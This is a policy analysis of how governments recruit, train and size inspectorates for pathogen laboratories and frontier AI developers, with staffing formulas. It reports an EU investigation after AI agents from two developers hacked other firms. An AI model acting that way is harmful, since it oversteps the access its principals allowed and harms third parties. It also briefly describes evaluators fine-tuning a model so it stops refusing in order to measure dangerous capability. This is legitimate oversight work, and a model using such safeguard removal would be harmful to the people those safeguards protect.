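# Recruiting technically competent inspectors for biocontainment laboratories and AI developers

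## What inspectors of pathogen laboratories and AI developers do, and who employs them

An inspectorate is the part of a regulator that visits, tests and reports on the organisations it regulates. Governments have run inspectorates for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens for decades. More recently, some have begun to supervise frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laboratory inspectors need to understand microbiology and containment engineering, while AI inspectors need to understand how large models are built and tested. People with this knowledge are scarce, and private employers want them too. AI companies in particular pay far more than a civil service does. A government has to decide what its inspectors will do before it can work out how many to hire or what to offer them, and the starting point for that decision is very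 different in the two fields.

### Inside a pathogen inspection

Laboratories that work with pathogens fall into four biosafety levels, each with its own working practices, safety equipment and building safeguards. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air or cause serious, potentially lethal infection, and level 4 is for exotic agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening airborne disease, sometimes with no treatment. Laboratories at both levels are called high-containment laboratories. These definitions come from *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress. The review's figures are dated, but inspection routines have probably changed less.

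GAO studied the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects US laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Congress laid the foundations for the programme in 1996, after someone obtained the plague bacterium by mail order, and greatly expanded it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Two agencies share the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers agents that threaten people, such as the Ebola virus. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers those that threaten animals and plants, such as the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. Both agencies cover the anthrax bacterium. At the end of 2016, 276 laboratories were registered, 238 of them with CDC.

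Inspectors must visit a laboratory before it can receive its certificate and start dangerous work, and its staff must also undergo an FBI security risk assessment. The certificate lasts at most three years. Inspectors return before each renewal and at least once in between, and the programme aims to inspect level 4 laboratories every year. Inspectors may enter any registered laboratory without warning, and in February 2017 the programme decided to make all its mid-term visits unannounced.

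During a visit, inspectors review the laboratory's registration, biosafety and security plans, inventory and training records, examine the space, and interview the people who work there. Their checklists combine the select agent regulations with the standard US biosafety manual and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health. One or two inspectors can cover a simple laboratory in a day, while a large complex can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks. CDC's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a public description of the programme from 2020, describes inspections as usually lasting about three days, with inspectors making about one trip a month. Inspectors also have to work out how the same regulations apply to very different laboratories, since some keep animals and others resemble food factories.

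After each inspection, the inspectors write a report, which the programme aims to issue within 30 days. In 2016 CDC missed that target for about 27 per cent of its reports, and the slowest took 224 business days. Late reports can delay laboratories in fixing the problems inspectors found. Between visits, inspectors also explain the rules to laboratories and process their requests to amend registrations, for example to add a member of staff or a room. One laboratory told GAO that it lost grant money because an amendment took more than a year.

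When inspectors find violations, the programme can propose a corrective action plan, suspend or revoke the registration, or refer the case to investigators who can fine a laboratory up to $500,000 for each violation. Suspected crimes go to the FBI. The programme suspended or revoked only ten registrations from 2003 through 2016.

Many of the experts whom GAO convened, and many laboratories, objected to the time inspectors spent counting vials and checking them against inventory records. A thief could take a little from a vial and grow more of it without changing the count. The programme had received no reports of theft since 2003, and its worst recent incidents were safety failures, including a Defense Department laboratory's shipments of live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. APHIS officials defended the emphasis on security as the programme's mandate, and added that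 it is much easier to see whether a door has a lock than to judge whether people carry out a procedure safely. Inspectors who lack expertise will drift towards whatever is easy to check, and there is no reason to expect inspectors of AI developers to do otherwise when they have piles of company documents in front of them.

### The British and Canadian employers

In Great Britain, the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), employs specialist inspectors for pathogen laboratories in its Microbiology and Biotechnology Unit. HSE became responsible for these laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, and for animal pathogens after a laboratory accidentally released foot-and-mouth virus in 2007. In July 2017 it regulated 434 high-containment laboratories. This figure is not directly comparable with the American one, because HSE regulates all hazardous pathogens,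 while the US programme covers only those on its list.

HSE inspects the equivalents of level 4 laboratories at least once a year. It lacks the resources to visit every level 3 laboratory, so it ranks them by risk, based on which pathogens they hold, how they use them and what an accident would do. On site, its inspectors sample the safety measures and ask whether the laboratory could contain the consequences of an incident, but they do not count vials at every visit. A separate body, the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, handles security, and its police advisers sometimes inspect jointly with HSE.

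Two agencies employ laboratory inspectors in Canada. The Public Health Agency of Canada licenses and inspects laboratories that work with human pathogens and toxins and with some animal pathogens. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency is responsible for the remaining animal pathogens, such as those that cause emerging animal diseases. The Public Health Agency expects a laboratory's own scientists to understand and manage the risks of their work, and its inspectors verify that they have done so. Inspectors still need enough expertise to tell a sound risk plan from one that only looks sound, although this role may seem to demand less of them.

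### The nearest AI counterparts

The closest equivalent in AI is the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). All providers must document their models and summarise their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including chemical and biological incidents, offensive cyber use and loss of control.

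Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly strong powers. Article 91 lets the Office require a provider to hand over documents and information. If the documents do not settle the matter, or the Office's panel of outside scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets it run its own model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For this it can demand technical access to the model, including source code. Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Sources disagree on the maximum fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million, while a later legal briefing on Mondaq gives 3 per cent or €15 million.

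The European Commission says the Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office and a provider discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. But the Office sent formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, published that weekend.

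According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. It is unclear whether a company could lawfully have ignored the requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request as long as it does not mislead.

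Those parallel rules also allow something much closer to a laboratory inspection. They come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law whose enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) lets AI Office officials enter a company's business premises, examine and copy records in any medium, question staff, and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision risks a daily penalty. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

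The right of entry covers only AI systems, such as chatbots, built by the same company or group as their underlying model, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The models themselves remain under Articles 91 to 93, which provide for requests for documents, tests and orders but not for visits. The right also applies only within the Union, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, are Californian companies. The Office can also inspect remotely, which will probably matter more to it than access to a sales office in Dublin or Paris.

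How early the Office can intervene is disputed. In October 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked other firms. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official, in a statement carried by Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But on the official's reading, AI inspectors have no authority over a model in testing until it leaves the test environment, whereas select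 agent inspectors see a laboratory before the agent arrives.

Britain and the United States rely on bodies with less legal authority. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. AISI has no statutory powers of inspection. Staff at both bodies do the technical testing that an inspector might do, but they cannot require developers to allow it.

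No AI regulator yet appears to run routine site inspections like those at pathogen laboratories. The AI Office has the right to enter some premises, but its known work so far consists of dialogues, information requests and the investigation that began in October. A government recruiting AI inspectors today is therefore hiring for a job that only partly exists, and it has no job description from another country to copy.

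### What effective oversight requires

GAO measured the Select Agent Program against five elements of effective oversight. GAO had used the same elements for nuclear safety and for oil and gas, where accidents are unlikely but can do great and widespread harm.

- Independence: the overseer stands structurally apart from the organisations it oversees.
- Ability to perform reviews: it has both the access and the working knowledge to check compliance.
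- Technical expertise: it employs enough people who can make sound judgements about safety and security.
- Transparency: those whom the work most affects can get at the key information.
- Enforcement authority: it has clear and adequate power to make organisations comply.

The programme fell short on all five. Staffing bears most directly on the first three. Technical expertise is a matter of staffing by definition, and the ability to perform reviews requires both a right of access, which a legislature can grant, and staff with the necessary knowledge. Recruitment cannot give an agency the power to revoke a licence, and what an agency publishes depends largely on law and policy.

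Inspectors' independence depends partly on how agencies are organised, but also on whether those agencies have enough specialists. CDC and APHIS both own laboratories on the register, so they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC would lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's. CDC inspectors still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew human pathogens. Some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they sometimes lacked the knowledge for every part of an inspection and depended on CDC colleagues, so the shortage of specialists created a conflict of interest.

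The AI Office has strengths that legislation can provide, since it can impose heavy fines and is not part of any AI developer, but it is short of staff. Christoph calls it significantly under-resourced for its mandate, and only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but it gives no figure and leaves funding to the ordinary budget procedure.

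## Deciding what an inspector must know, and training for the rest

A regulator hiring inspectors has to decide what recruits must already know and what it can teach them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) clearly separates the two in *Specialist Inspector of Health and Safety*, a September 2024 advertisement for a molecular biologist to join its Microbiology and Biotechnology Unit.

### What HSE recruits for and what it teaches

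HSE would only assess applicants who had a PhD in a molecular biological science, such as virology, immunology or genetics. They also needed extensive practical experience of modern molecular and genetic modification techniques, and a record of peer-reviewed publications. HSE asked for much less on containment. Candidates had to understand how to work safely in a laboratory at containment level 2, 3 or 4, the British equivalents of the biosafety levels. Someone who had never worked above level 2 could therefore qualify if they seemed able to become proficient in high containment and risk assessment later.

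HSE did not ask for knowledge of the law or experience of inspection. Its inspectors visit laboratories and review their risk assessments, but they also investigate accidents, take enforcement action and give expert evidence in legal proceedings. Recruits learn this side of the job in a two-year Specialist Training Programme, which they take during probation and must pass in full. *HM Specialist Inspector*, an HSE advertisement for another specialism, describes the programme as a mixture of e-learning, online tutorials, workshops and a legal assessment. The molecular biologist would also receive technical training on major hazards and learn on the job.

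The principle is to hire scientists and teach them to inspect. This makes sense because a doctorate and years of laboratory work take much longer to acquire than a working knowledge of safety law, and a regulator is poorly placed to provide them. But HSE also teaches some technical subjects, because the molecular biologists it hires may have little experience of the buildings they will inspect.

Inspectors use the legal training when they gather evidence for a prosecution. In 2025, courts in Exeter fined two companies, the current and previous operators of a high-containment facility, £52,000 and £35,000, plus about £26,000 each in costs, according to HSE's *Fine for companies following failures at high-containment facility*. Both pleaded guilty. An inspector working on such a case has to know which regulation a company has broken and what a court will accept as proof, and wouldn't learn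 either from a career in microbiology.

Recruiting and training an inspector can take well over two years. HSE advertised the molecular biology post on 10 September 2024 and planned interviews for the week of 4 November. After security vetting and a notice period, a successful candidate could hardly have started much before January 2025, and would then have finished the programme in early 2027. HSE set no date for a first solo inspection. Recruits probably join visits with experienced colleagues long before they qualify, but the unit does not have them as fully trained inspectors for about two years, and the colleagues who supervise them have less time for their own inspections. The training also limits who can take the job. HSE would consider part-time applicants for the molecular biology post only if they could work at least four days a week. For a post in occupational hygiene, which deals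 with controlling health hazards at work, it accepted only full-time applicants because of the demands of the course.

At HSE, hiring a specialist scientist shortens an inspector's development programme by at most a year. General inspectors, who do not specialise in one science, follow a programme of up to three years and then a further year of professional development, according to HSE. This suggests that most of the time goes on learning to regulate, whatever the recruit knew before. In HSE's *Regulatory Training Programme Information* (2019), the practical unit of the general inspectors' diploma covers planning, inspections, investigations, enforcement notices and legal proceedings. Trainees who fail an assessment twice cannot pass the diploma, and without it they cannot remain inspectors.

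HSE has hired this way for years. Its slides from 2012 describe 11 specialist inspectors of biological agents, all with previous careers in microbiology, biotechnology, biosafety or genetic modification, and all with legal and inspector training. It was still hiring this way in June 2026, when applicants for its *Specialist Inspector* post in occupational hygiene had to hold a professional certificate before starting the training programme and be willing to become chartered members of their professional society within two years of finishing it.

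### Why advanced degrees did not make US inspections consistent

The Select Agent Program also recruits highly qualified scientists. In 2017 the vast majority of its inspectors held advanced degrees, according to GAO. Many CDC inspectors had doctorates in microbiology or a related field, and many APHIS inspectors had doctorates in veterinary medicine. Most of the laboratory representatives GAO interviewed thought inspectors generally had the right expertise. But internal reviews at the two agencies found that inspectors differed in their skills, their knowledge of the regulations and the way they conducted inspections. Several laboratories complained that inspectors had imposed their own views of good practice as requirements.

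In summer 2015, CDC's director, Tom Frieden, ordered a 90-day review of the agency's part of the programme. The published summary, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, contains little evidence about inspectors. The reviewers noted that some laboratories had reported that inspectors' skills and approaches varied, but did not give the number of laboratories or any examples, and they had not yet involved APHIS. More usefully, they told the programme to separate the inspection checklist items that inspectors could record as quantities from those that required judgement, and to concentrate its extra guidance, training and coordination between teams on the second group.

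The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department, collected better evidence. For the 2018 report *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements*, investigators chose 22 laboratories of different sizes and types, identified the 29 inspectors who had carried out their renewal inspections in 2015, and in March 2017 surveyed the 24 who still worked for the programme. All 24 replied, and they made up more than half of the roughly 40 inspectors CDC then employed.

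The survey covered only one of the inspectors' duties, which is to check that registered laboratories have properly carried out the self-inspections required at least once a year. Of the 24 CDC inspectors, 23 said that unclear requirements or insufficient training caused difficulties for CDC, the laboratories or both. Twenty-one said these problems affected CDC's own oversight; 18 of them blamed unclear requirements and 17 blamed insufficient training, including 14 who blamed both. Ten inspectors reported that they and their colleagues applied the requirement inconsistently, and 11 of the 21 participating laboratories had the same impression.

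Much of the confusion came from the programme's guidance. Officials told the investigators that 10 of the 22 sections of the regulations applied to internal inspections, but the programme had not clearly told laboratories which 10 and had published checklists for only 8 of them. The investigators recommended clearer requirements and more training for inspectors and laboratories, and CDC agreed.

These proportions may not hold for all CDC inspectors, because the investigators did not choose the laboratories at random. They did not test anyone's scientific knowledge either, but their other figures suggest that inspectors were quite capable of finding faults. On average, CDC inspectors found problems under five of the ten relevant sections, while laboratories that inspected themselves found problems under about one. The gap is slightly misleading because 6 of the 20 laboratories had inspected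 themselves after CDC's visit, when they might already have fixed the problems. Still, the American inspectors seem to have struggled more with applying the rules evenly than with the science. A good training programme can teach them to apply regulations consistently, which a doctorate does not do.

HSE's two years of legal training should help with this problem. But no comparable survey of HSE's inspectors appears to exist, so it is hard to know whether they are more consistent than American inspectors.

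### Why a team needs engineers as well as microbiologists

A high-containment laboratory keeps its air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms, so that air leaks in rather than out, and it filters the air it expels. If a fan fails or a filter leaks, pathogens can escape even when the scientists have made no mistakes. To judge whether the system will contain pathogens, an inspector needs to understand how it behaves when parts of it break.

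GAO found that APHIS had assigned one of its security specialists to inspect ventilation systems as well. GAO attributed such assignments to workload, which had also made it harder for the programme to keep staff. Someone with a background in security can confirm that a laboratory has a test certificate for its ventilation, but may not notice that the engineers who issued it tested the wrong thing. APHIS hired a facilities specialist in August 2017. Its officials told GAO that they needed more training in decontamination and in the facilities and engineering aspects of laboratories.

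Hiring more microbiologists or veterinarians would not have solved this problem. HSE divides the work between disciplines. Research microbiologists, specialists who inspect high-containment laboratories, and experts in human factors, protective equipment and ventilation all teach on HSE's *Biosafety*, its course on working safely at containment level 3. Human factors specialists study how procedures, equipment and working conditions lead people to make mistakes. The human factors engineering post advertised in HSE's *Specialist Inspector* is in the same division as the microbiology unit and has the same two-year training programme.

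Even within the microbiology unit, expertise is spread across the team. The Healthcare Infection Society's *How does the HSE investigate and enforce* describes the unit's members as specialists in microbiology, biotechnology and biocontainment, with collective experience in research, clinical and industrial work. A molecular biologist can join such a unit without being able to assess an air-handling system, as long as someone else can and the biologist knows when to call them.

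A small inspectorate has difficulty covering every discipline it needs. APHIS had only 11 inspector posts in 2017, so one resignation could leave it without expertise in a discipline. It can train some inspectors more deeply than others, as in 2016, when it gave two of them extra training for level 4 laboratories. But it also needs to know which disciplines it would lose if each inspector left. GAO recommended that CDC and APHIS work together to assess their staffing and training needs, because each had planned mainly for itself.

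### A specification for AI inspectors

A job specification for AI inspectors can start from the tasks a regulator has the power to carry out. The AI Office needs people who can review documents, test models and, in some cases, inspect premises, whereas AISI and CAISI mainly need testers. The table separates what everyone on a team should know from what the team can leave to specialists.

| Area | Every inspector | At least one specialist on the team |
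|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Can tell which conclusions a test result supports | Designs tests, chooses comparisons and analyses uncertainty |
| Training and fine-tuning | Knows the stages of building a model and the records each should leave | Modifies models and reads a developer's code |
| Security | Knows what a developer must protect, and from whom | Checks access controls, networks and the isolation of test environments |
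| Biology and cyber | Recognises when a question needs an expert | Judges whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory or on a real network |
| Investigation and law | Knows the regulator's powers and handles evidence properly | Leads interviews, preserves digital records and prepares enforcement cases |

A single test may need most of these specialists. Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. A biologist identifies the steps where a novice would need help, and writes tasks and a marking scheme. An evaluation specialist decides how often to run each task and what to compare the results with, such as the performance of people who have only a search engine.

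A machine learning engineer then tries to get the model to perform as well as it can. The engineer may reword the questions, give the model tools or fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) so that it stops refusing to answer. Otherwise, a low score might show only that the model refused the task or that the testers worded the questions badly. Someone must also confirm that the tested model is the one the company sells. If the result leads to a fine, a lawyer must show how the Office obtained the result and why it justifies the fine.

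A regulator of AI developers could easily repeat APHIS's mistake. A developer has to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A researcher who designs excellent biological tests may know very little about protecting a computer network. If the regulator sends that researcher to check the developer's security because nobody else is free, the researcher can read the security policy but will probably struggle to tell whether the developer's engineers could bypass it.

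HSE's division between the skills it hires for and the skills it teaches should mostly work for an AI regulator too. The regulator can teach an experienced machine learning engineer to serve a formal request and record an interview far more easily than it can teach a lawyer to fine-tune a model. Its investigators and enforcement lawyers are the exception, because they already have the legal skills and need to learn enough about models to ask good questions.

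HSE's academic requirements are less suitable. A publication record is useful evidence of skill when scientists publish most of their work, but AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, so a strict publication requirement would exclude some of the engineers who know those methods best. A PhD and laboratory experience still make sense for the team's biologist, who has to judge whether instructions would work in a laboratory. A practical test would be more informative for the engineers and evaluation specialists. HSE already asks candidates for a presentation and a written exercise. An AI regulator could give candidates a flawed evaluation report and some time with a model, then ask them what the evaluation missed.

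Inconsistent inspection will probably be a bigger problem for AI regulators than it was for the Select Agent Program. The program's inspectors had detailed regulations, checklists and a widely accepted biosafety manual, and they still disagreed. AI inspectors have new rules and no test methods as well established as that manual. CDC's remedy would suit them well. They can check uniformly whether a developer recorded the model version, the date of a test and the number of runs, but they need judgement to decide whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. To train that judgement, several inspectors could assess the same file separately and then compare conclusions.

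Rather than wait two years for a fully trained inspector, an AI regulator could let recruits take on duties in stages. A new engineer could start by testing models, which requires no power to search premises or question witnesses, and take on other duties after training for each. Regulators in the Netherlands do something similar with the biological safety officers whom laboratories employ to oversee work on genetically modified organisms. According to GAO, these officers take a two-day course in the law and are usually accredited first for the lower containment levels. They need more experience and another review before they can be accredited for higher ones. Two days would not be enough training for an inspector who might have to defend a case in court, but the staged approach would let an AI regulator use its recruits' technical skills while those skills are still current.

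### How quickly technical skills go out of date

AI experts often say that their knowledge goes out of date faster than knowledge in other fields. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it directly for AI or biocontainment inspectors, and pathogen regulators also struggle to keep up. CDC inspectors told GAO that they needed more training on advances in laboratory techniques and equipment, and APHIS officials listed the same subjects among their own gaps.

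The American rules had fallen behind too. According to CDC, the programme counted a select agent as identified only if a laboratory had grown it in culture, although molecular tests could be faster and more sensitive. A laboratory that confirmed a disease by a molecular test alone did not have to report it, and the programme's safety and security rules did not cover its samples. The reviewers asked for a plan to include molecular tests in the definition.

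The basics of laboratory safety change slowly. In 2017, American inspectors were still using an edition of the biosafety manual published in December 2009. An AI inspector could not rely on a testing manual that old, because developers replace their leading models within months and a test stops being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks.

An AI inspector's familiarity with particular models, software tools and tests goes out of date fastest, while knowledge of statistics, experimental design, interviewing and the basic principles of computer security lasts much longer. Knowledge of the law would normally last too, but the AI Office acquired its powers of entry only in August 2026, through an amendment, so its legal training will also need regular revision. When recruiting, a regulator should therefore give more weight to the skills that last and to evidence that a candidate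 keeps learning. HSE does this to some extent by including the ability to maintain and develop relevant technical expertise in the "essential criteria" for its molecular biologist.

After recruitment, inspectors need time and money to keep their knowledge current. In the United States, CDC and APHIS inspectors told GAO that they rarely attended outside conferences or courses because of their workload and travel. They also had to compete for training funds with agency scientists outside the programme. The agencies gave priority to people presenting at conferences, and inspectors seldom had anything to present because conference organisers are not usually interested in inspection work. A separate training budget for inspectors would remove this disadvantage. AI inspectors could also publish their test methods, as long as they revealed no company secrets.

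Both agencies had begun to spend more on training by 2017. CDC had one training post in its part of the programme and decided it needed three more, but by August it was hiring for only one of them. APHIS had relied largely on CDC's training, which did not always cover the inspection of animal facilities, and it obtained money for a full-time training coordinator. These posts should make training more regular, but they do not give inspectors practice in new laboratory techniques.

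Rotating inspectors could help, depending on where they go. HHS OIG suggested that CDC move inspectors between inspection teams so that they would adopt consistent procedures and learn from one another. This might reduce the disagreements over internal inspections, but it would not return inspectors to the laboratory. To keep their technical skills current, they would need to spend periods doing research or hands-on testing.

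AI regulators have an advantage here, because testing models is part of their job. Staff at AISI and CAISI practise their technical skills whenever they evaluate a new model, whereas a laboratory inspector does not grow pathogens during a visit. The AI Office could get the same benefit by having the people who review companies' documents take turns on its model evaluations and by giving them time to try new methods. It is not clear how much time they would need. The American inspectors gave up conferences because they had inspections to do, and AI inspectors will probably give up research for the same reason unless the regulator counts research time when deciding how many people to hire.

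## Working out how many inspectors are needed

Inspections, training and research all draw on the same working days, and a simple formula gives a first estimate of how many people a regulator needs to cover them:

inspectors needed = (inspections a year × people per inspection × working days per person) ÷ (working days a year × share free for inspections)

The working days per person include preparation, the visit and the report. The share free for inspections allows for an inspector's other work, such as training, meetings and answering laboratories' questions.

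### Estimating the number of laboratory inspectors

The 276 laboratories in the Select Agent Program each required two inspections in every three-year registration, or 184 inspections a year in total. If each inspection took three people ten working days each, the programme would have 5,520 person-days of inspection work a year. An inspector who worked 220 days a year and had 60 per cent of them free for inspections could do 132 days of this work, so the programme would need about 42 inspectors.

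Only the number of inspections comes from GAO's figures. The team size, days and availability are illustrative, and changing any of them changes the answer a lot.

| Assumptions | Days of work a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, ten days each | 5,520 | 42 |
| Two people, ten days each | 3,680 | 28 |
| Five people, ten days each | 9,200 | 70 |
| Three people, seven days each | 3,864 | 29 |
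| Three people, 15 days each | 8,280 | 63 |
| Three people, ten days each, with half their time free for inspections | 5,520 | 50 |

Laboratories also differ too much for an average to be very reliable. A large complex that occupies ten inspectors for two weeks takes 100 days of work on site alone. If preparation and reports brought that to 150 days, ten such inspections a year would occupy more than 11 inspectors. Inspecting level 4 laboratories annually adds relatively little work, because each gets only one more visit every three years than the others.

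The programme had more inspectors than the example requires. In August 2017 CDC had 51 inspector posts, 7 of them vacant, and APHIS had 11, up from 7 in 2015. If all the APHIS posts were filled, the programme had 55 inspectors. GAO still found that the programme struggled to hire and keep enough qualified people to do the work on time.

The way the two agencies divided the work may be part of the explanation. On the same assumptions, CDC needed about 36 inspectors for its 238 laboratories and APHIS about 6 for its 38, so APHIS's seven posts in 2015 would have been enough. But APHIS inspectors probably made more trips than the example assumes. They told GAO that they generally spent 50 to 75 per cent of their time travelling. At the example's rate of about 13 inspections a year, each trip would have to last more than eight working days to reach even 50 per cent. APHIS was also supposed to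 lead inspections of CDC's own laboratories, so its workload was larger than its share of the register suggests.

The formula also treats the frequency of inspections as fixed, although a government can choose it. If HSE had about as many specialist inspectors in 2017 as in 2012, when it had 11, each covered about 40 high-containment laboratories, while each American inspector covered five. HSE managed with fewer people because its visits were based on risk and its checks were narrower. If the Select Agent Program had inspected the less risky half of its laboratories once every three years instead of twice, it would have needed about 31 inspectors under the original assumptions.

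### Work that the formula leaves out

The ten days in the example do not include travel. Two days of travel per person would raise the estimate from 42 inspectors to 50. Travel also limits how many inspections people are willing or allowed to do. CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40 per cent of their time, while APHIS had no cap.

Inspectors also need time between visits to handle requests to amend registrations. Laboratory representatives told GAO that the programme took from a couple of weeks to several months to approve simple amendments, such as staff changes, and a year or more to approve major ones, such as new laboratory space. The programme had not routinely tracked these times, so it had little basis for estimating how many staff it needed for this work. Suppose each laboratory requests ten amendments a year and each amendment takes an inspector one day. Amendments would then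 take 2,760 days a year, about three-quarters of the 3,700 or so days that the 42 inspectors in the example have between them for everything other than inspections. Each inspector would have about 22 days a year left for training, advice and emergencies.

Emergencies are the hardest part to plan for. Even after the hiring of 2016 and 2017, officials told GAO that the programme might struggle to meet its inspection schedule if it also had to respond to incidents like those at CDC and the Defense Department in 2014 and 2015. An investigation that occupied ten inspectors for six weeks would take 300 days of work, as much as ten ordinary inspections.

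The shortage showed up in late reports more than in missed visits. According to GAO, the health department's inspector general concluded in May 2017 that CDC had generally met its inspection goals. But 36 per cent of CDC's inspection reports missed the 30-day target in 2015, and 27 per cent missed it in 2016. APHIS's reports took 36 days on average in 2014, and some took more than 100. CDC named workload as a key reason for its delays, although severe violations and inspection scheduling also contributed. A regulator that judges its staffing only by completed visits could easily miss this kind of shortage, because inspectors can keep to the schedule by putting off their reports.

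A regulator also needs more posts than working inspectors. If 10 per cent of the 42 inspectors left each year and their replacements took two years to train, as at HSE, about eight trainees would be on the staff at any time, making 50 people in all. If one post in seven were vacant, as at CDC in 2017, the regulator would need about 58 posts. That is close to the 62 posts the two agencies had, but the match is partly luck because so many of the numbers are illustrative. Trainees can help with inspections before they qualify, so the estimate may be slightly high.

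Understaffing can also feed on itself, because each departure leaves more travel and paperwork for those who remain.

### Planning and staffing since 2017

CDC wrote a workforce plan for its own part of the programme in 2016, before GAO called for joint planning. By then, APHIS had identified the posts it needed in a five-year business plan and used money from a contingency fund to fill them.

GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented. The agencies assessed their training needs together in December 2017, and by October 2019 APHIS had carried out a joint workforce assessment focused mainly on inspections. In September 2020 the agencies introduced 12 joint courses for new inspectors and 6 for experienced ones. Since 2019 the programme has used a new computer system to see where it needs staff and move them there. However, GAO describes a series of assessments, and mentions neither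 a single joint plan nor a target number of inspectors.

By September 2020, the programme had also begun to schedule inspections by risk, scoring each laboratory on factors such as its size, the pathogens it held and its past violations. This should help the programme use its inspectors better, but makes the figure of two inspections every three years a less reliable guide to its present workload.

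Reports now reach laboratories faster. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published its latest figures in June. In 2025, when both departments temporarily ran out of funding, it issued 164 final reports, 88 per cent of them within 30 business days. The average report took 19 business days. If there were also 164 inspections, the original assumptions would give about 37 inspectors. However, the program warns against treating the number of reports as the number of inspections, because some of the reports concerned inspections from late 2024.

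Neither agency seems to have published a newer count of its inspectors or explained how the federal staff cuts of 2025 and 2026 affected them. Prompt reports are mildly reassuring, but a programme that had lost inspectors could still report on time by carrying out fewer or simpler inspections. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 described registered laboratories as compliant overall. This does not show that the programme has enough inspectors, because one with too few would probably find fewer violations.

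### Estimating the number of AI evaluators

The same formula works for an AI regulator if model evaluations take the place of inspections. Suppose the regulator supervises ten developers and carries out six evaluations a year at each, and each evaluation takes four people 30 working days. That makes 7,200 person-days of work a year. If each person has 132 days available a year, the regulator needs about 55 evaluators.

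All these numbers are illustrative. They are based on less evidence than the laboratory figures, because no regulator appears to have a record of compulsory evaluations from which to estimate team sizes or durations.

| Assumptions | Days of work a year | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Six evaluations at each of ten developers, four people for 30 days | 7,200 | 55 |
| Three evaluations at each developer | 3,600 | 27 |
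| Six people per evaluation | 10,800 | 82 |
| 60 days per evaluation | 14,400 | 109 |
| Two full evaluations at each developer, plus four short re-tests by two people for five days | 2,800 | 21 |
| Six full evaluations, with one day a week kept free for research | 7,200 | 82 |

By this calculation, keeping one day a week free for research would reduce each evaluator's available days from 132 to 88 and add 27 people to the staff. Half a day a week might be enough for people who test models anyway, and would bring the total staff to about 65.

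In these examples, ten developers need more staff than 276 laboratories do, because each developer takes 720 days of work a year and each laboratory takes only 20. A laboratory's building and routines usually change slowly, so much of what an inspector learns on one visit still applies at the next, but an evaluation of a model applies only to the version the regulator tested. The amount of work a developer takes therefore depends mainly on how many models it releases and how much each differs from the last.

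In the table, replacing four of the six evaluations with short re-tests reduces the staff from 55 to 21, so the regulator has a strong reason to decide in advance which changes call for a full evaluation. But a short re-test is only enough if the new model is similar to the old one. If a developer has given a model new tools or fine-tuned it on new material, a few repeated questions could easily miss an important new ability.

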